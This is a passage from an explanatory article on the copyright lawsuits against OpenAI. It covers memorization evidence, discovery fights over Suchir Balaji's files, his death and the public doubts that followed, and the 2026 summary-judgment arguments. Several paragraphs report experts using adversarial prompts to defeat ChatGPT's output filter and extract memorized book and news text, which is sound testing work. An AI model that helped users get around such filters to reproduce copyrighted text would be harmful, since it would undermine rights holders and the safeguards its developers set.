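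The newspapers' cases produced similar numbers. A separate brief, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reports 24 verbatim matches with the publishers' articles in 20 million conversations. The publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and the longest passage the brief mentions from these searches was 43 words.

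Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with the books or articles at issue. The rates therefore measure how rarely users receive copied text, not how readily ChatGPT would supply it to someone who wanted it. OpenAI's expert also tested this by asking ChatGPT about 710 randomly chosen articles, and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. Using prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the expert recovered an average of 2.3% of the text of 19 articles.

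The plaintiffs tried much harder to get the models to reproduce text. According to OpenAI, their expert sent its models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied a passage from a book and told the model to continue it. About 28,000 of the attempts, or 0.53%, worked. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the novel. All three excerpts longer than 300 words came from a book by Martin, which fits the evidence that models memorize text that appears often in their training data. OpenAI notes that the longest excerpt also appears in Amazon's free sample of the book. Most of the plaintiffs' evidence about outputs is redacted in the public version of their brief, so the details of these tests come from OpenAI.

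The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on versions of GPT that the public cannot use. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they tested for, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. OpenAI presents this as a failure, but PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* puts the Times's share of the collection alone at just over six million articles, so a rate of up to 2.6% could mean more than 150,000 partly memorized Times articles.

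The publishers also dispute the sample of 20 million conversations. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and compressing tens of billions more into a form that nobody could search. It says OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to accept as fact that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a substantial scale. That request was still pending in September 2026.

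If the accusations are true, they give good reason to distrust OpenAI's exact figures, but they don't show that the missing conversations were full of copied articles. The clearest bias the publishers describe is a shortage of conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. That shortage matters much more for their complaint about live copying from their websites than for the question of what the model memorized in training.

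OpenAI's output filter could affect the count of memorized text more. It checks answers against passages that internal tests showed the models were likely to reproduce, so the logs understate how much the models would have copied without it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter. The sample of 108 million is probably these plus the original 20 million, since the numbers add up. If so, copying from the books was rare even before the filter.

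### How courts have treated the amount copied

Courts can consider both how much of a work goes into a model and how much comes out. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a song parody, the Supreme Court asked whether the amount taken was "reasonable in relation to the purpose of the copying". Someone with a good enough reason may therefore copy an entire work. The Google Books court added that the most important consideration is how much of the work the copying makes available to the public as a competing substitute.

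Both California judges accepted the copying of whole books. In *Bartz*, Alsup reasoned that training reasonably required a very large number of works, so using any one of them was about as reasonable as using another. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found that Meta reasonably needed to use the books in full. The plaintiffs' experts in that case had extracted no more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books from Meta's models. Memorization varies so much from book to book that this result can be correct even though an entire book has been reconstructed from a Llama model. An author whose book a model had largely memorized could bring a much stronger case.

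Balaji states in his essay that copying whole works weighs against fair use, but he does not mention that a court can readily accept the developer's need for complete works once it finds training highly transformative. This argument, like his licensing argument, therefore depends heavily on factor 1.

Balaji was right that copyright protects more than exact wording, but courts already test for this by asking whether two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. That excludes facts and grammar, which his measure counts. Sidney Stein, the judge in the New York cases, ruled in 2025 that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with the original article.

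The authors now argue that OpenAI did not need their books in particular. For their motion, they accept that training may have required an enormous amount of text. But they say OpenAI concedes that it could have built a working general model without *A Game of Thrones*, and that a developer could train on any large collection, including books whose copyright has expired. OpenAI answers, as Alsup did, that the need for so much text justifies using each book in full. If Stein requires a reason for copying each work, factor 3 could count against OpenAI even if little of any book reaches its users.

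## The New York Times lawsuit and the public response to Balaji's death

On November 18, 2024, less than four weeks after Balaji went public, lawyers for the New York Times asked the court to have OpenAI search his files for evidence. They wanted to add him and three others to a list of eight current and former employees that already included Sutskever and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. The lawyers wrote that Balaji would have "unique and relevant documents" supporting their claim of willful infringement, according to Legal Dive. Lawyers for a group of book authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, also sought his records, O'Brien reports.

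Willfulness raises the possible damages. US law normally caps statutory damages at $30,000 for each infringed work, but the cap rises to $150,000 if the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the risk. Lawyers often look for proof of this in internal messages. Balaji was an obvious person to ask about because he had worked on GPT-4's data and later called its use illegal. But his friends did not recall him raising copyright with them, and if he said equally little at work, his files may have held less than the lawyers hoped.

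### What the request meant

Before a US trial, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, a stage called discovery. A large company cannot search everything it holds, so the parties agree, or a judge decides, whose files it must search. Lawyers call these people custodians. Custodians don't have to answer questions, unlike witnesses, who testify under oath either in court or beforehand in a recorded interview called a deposition.

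Some later coverage blurred this distinction. Garfinkle and Schwartz wrote that the Times had named Balaji as a witness and that he was prepared to testify. He was willing, and told the Associated Press in late October that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases, of which he considered the Times's lawsuit the "most serious". But the November request, as Legal Dive quotes it, was for documents, and no lawyer had deposed him when he died. Sutskever, by contrast, was listed as a proposed custodian and later scheduled for a deposition on February 24, according to a January 2026 letter to the court from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Brook and Nelson (2026).

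Judges sometimes refuse to add custodians. In the authors' California case, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman (2025) refused to add another because the authors already had an unusually large number of custodians and had offered no new reason. No public report shows that the New York court approved the request for Balaji's files, that OpenAI produced them, or that anyone has cited them. The files could still be among the evidence, much of which is redacted.

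Balaji's death meant he could not testify, but it did not affect the files OpenAI already held. Under the rules of evidence, his statements to reporters after he left OpenAI are generally hearsay, out-of-court statements that a party can't use to prove that what was said is true. But the plaintiffs could generally use messages he wrote about his work while OpenAI employed him.

Balaji's testimony would probably not have decided the case. Hulbert, the intellectual property lawyer who had commented on Balaji's claims in October, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the Times would likely have used it "for color" in front of a jury. Judges rarely let witnesses argue about what the law means, so Balaji's views on fair use would have counted for little. He could have described how OpenAI chose and handled its data, but he had said almost nothing about that in public. Garfinkle and Schwartz note that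 he disclosed no new inside information, and that some people therefore object to calling him a whistleblower. His essay relied on published studies, court rulings and experiments an outsider could have run.

### His death and the official findings

San Francisco police found Balaji dead in his apartment on November 26, 2024. He was 26. The city's chief medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and police said their initial investigation had found no evidence of foul play.

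His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, did not accept the ruling. They hired two forensic specialists and said the specialists' reports raised questions about it. On January 31, 2025, they sued the police for the full case report. Their lawyer was more cautious and said he would not call the private autopsy conclusive proof of murder.

The police and the medical examiner responded to the lawsuit on February 14 with a joint letter and the examiner's 13-page report. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the examiner found no evidence for any conclusion other than suicide. The police, who had investigated separately, found insufficient evidence of homicide and closed the case. Ramarao said that she and her husband were reviewing the report. The official conclusion had not changed as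 of April 2025.

### Tributes and public doubt

OpenAI said it was devastated by the news. In a later statement, on January 16, 2025, it called Balaji a valued member of the team and said it had offered to help the police. In his tribute, Schulman praised Balaji's work on WebGPT and remembered his "knack for finding simple solutions and writing elegant code that worked".

Doubts about the ruling spread mainly through people with large audiences. On December 29, Ramarao called on X for an FBI investigation, and her post drew nearly three million views. Elon Musk replied that the death did not seem like a suicide. Musk co-founded OpenAI, now runs a competitor and has long feuded with Altman. In January the broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed Ramarao for more than an hour. The same day Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, backed the call for an FBI investigation and said the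 parents deserved answers. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Musk, Carlson and Khanna spoke before the authorities released the February report, when little official information was public. Khanna asked for an investigation, while Musk cast doubt on the result of one. Speculation grew online, and an anonymous person launched a cryptocurrency, supposedly to pay the parents' legal costs. One of Balaji's friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the constant news made it harder to come to terms with what had happened.

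Balaji's copyright argument received much less scrutiny than his death. Hulbert told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" without a thorough understanding of the subject. Another intellectual property lawyer, who asked not to be named because of the conspiracy theories, said the essay misunderstood the law in fundamental ways. Neither lawyer is quoted identifying a specific mistake, though the essay's failure to separate protected expression from facts would be a fair example.

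### The lawsuits come together

The Authors Guild and more than a dozen writers sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the Times sued that December. On April 3, 2025, the federal panel that groups related lawsuits brought these and other cases together before Judge Stein in New York. The news plaintiffs now include the Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis. Together they accuse OpenAI of copying 10.8 million works.

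Stein dismissed some of the publishers' claims in April 2025 and more in August 2026, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account on OpenAI's website. The central question of fair use remained.

The plaintiffs kept looking for evidence from insiders. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders’ Files* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the authors were still asking for more people's files, including those of two Anthropic co-founders who had worked at OpenAI. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for two memos by Sutskever, one of them about his concerns with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In March, Magistrate Judge Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of Brockman's journal, Bloomberg Law reports.

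One dispute concerned the area Balaji had worked in. In July 2026, after questioning an OpenAI employee under oath, the publishers asked the court to punish the company. Their lawyers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had misled the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and chat logs for the publishers' articles. The public court documents leave out most of the employee's testimony, so outsiders can't check the accusation. Balaji might have been able to say how searchable the training data was, at least for GPT-4.

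### The motions of September 2026

Discovery finished that summer, and on September 4 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant this only when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. Stein can deny both requests and send the case to a jury.

The publishers mainly argue that chatbots substitute for their work. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quoted Microsoft's lead lawyer as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving a list of links. Balaji had made much the same point with his programming example.

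The publishers also deny that training is transformative. They say the two California rulings don't apply, because the authors in those cases had not shown that the models' outputs competed with their books. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, the Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead, whose rulings bind him. That does not clearly help the publishers, because OpenAI bases much of its defence on the Second Circuit's Google Books decision.

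In its brief against the publishers, OpenAI argues that journalists write to engage readers, while the company used their articles to teach a model general patterns of language and facts about the world. OpenAI also argues that news gets weaker copyright protection because it is mostly factual. Its examples include sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. These are easy cases for OpenAI's argument, since a long investigative article contains far more of its author's expression.

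On market harm, OpenAI replies that satisfying a reader's demand for information is not the kind of substitution copyright law prevents. It also cites a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, who examined individual users' browsing data and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized this study but produced no measurements of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. It also points out that the Times has more revenue and subscribers than before ChatGPT.

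Goldfarb's result can be true even though ChatGPT drew visitors away from Stack Overflow. People go to a programming forum to solve a specific problem, which a chatbot can often do, but many visit a newspaper for the latest news. The Times's growth is weaker evidence, because its revenue might have grown faster without ChatGPT. OpenAI also notes that two-thirds of the Times articles at issue appeared before 1981, so answers based on them would hardly reduce demand for today's news. Those answers could still reduce the value of the archive, which a publisher can license.

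OpenAI defends its web browsing separately. When a question needs current information, ChatGPT sends a query to a search engine, reads excerpts from relevant pages and writes an answer with links. WebGPT, the 2021 system that Balaji helped lead, worked similarly. OpenAI says the browsing feature only extracts facts and doesn't show users the excerpts. It also argues that websites gave implied permission by not blocking its software, and that the Times took almost a year to block it.

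Fair use could apply differently to browsing than to training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on October 29 to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the foundation considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

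The publishers also claim that OpenAI unlawfully removed bylines and other ownership details when it prepared its training data. A separate law forbids intentionally removing such details when the remover has reason to know that this will enable or hide infringement. OpenAI replies that its software extracted readable text from web code and was not meant to do either. It also argues that removing the details for a fair use cannot break this law, which would make the claim depend partly on whether training is fair use.

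The authors rely more on piracy and market dilution. The Authors Guild (2026), announcing their motion, accuses OpenAI of downloading books from pirate websites and describes "a torrent of AI-generated books" entering the market. It quotes OpenAI's head of model writing quality as saying his "research mission" was to have GPT models write the last two books of George R.R. Martin's unfinished series. The remark supports the claim that OpenAI wanted its models to do novelists' work, but it does not show how many sales any author lost. The authors in *Kadrey* had lost their case for lack of evidence of dilution.

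### The government's brief

The US government sided with OpenAI in the case. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated September 1, argues that courts must judge each use of a work separately, and that training a model and answering a user's question are separate uses. It argues that training can't replace the original because it shows nothing to the public, and that a copied passage in an answer needs its own analysis.

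The government would exclude ChatGPT's answers from the question of whether training is fair use. If Stein accepts this, most of Balaji's argument fails, because he judged the copying by what those answers do to the market. Later that month, however, the Third Circuit in *Ross* judged the training by what the finished product was for. Stein doesn't have to follow either the government or the Third Circuit.

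The government also rejects market dilution. It notes that Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and argues that under the dilution theory she would have owed him money for everything she later published. The comparison leaves out scale, which was Chhabria's main reason for taking dilution seriously. The brief also dismisses the Copyright Office's support for the theory, so two parts of the federal government disagree about it.

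In the policy part of its brief, the government argues that compulsory licence fees would favor the largest technology companies, which can afford them, and would mostly benefit established media with big archives. It also says restricting training would weaken national security and help foreign competitors. But it takes no position on whether a licensing system could work, and the deals Balaji cited show that at least some publishers and developers can agree on terms.

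### Waiting for a ruling

On October 6 the court granted an OpenAI motion about a study the plaintiffs had cited. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they paid for the study, and the plaintiffs then withdrew it. The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence and gives OpenAI a reason to question the plaintiffs' other evidence, but it doesn't settle the issue the study addressed.

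Later in October the publishers filed their opposition. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they told Stein that OpenAI and Microsoft imagine a world where they can freely copy entire articles. On October 30 OpenAI published extracts from 20 outside briefs that support fair use for training, including the government's. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many briefs there were in total or mention any that supported the publishers. One of the 20 is Sag's neutral brief.

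Stein had not ruled by early November 2026. If he finds that the important facts are in dispute, a trial could follow in 2027.
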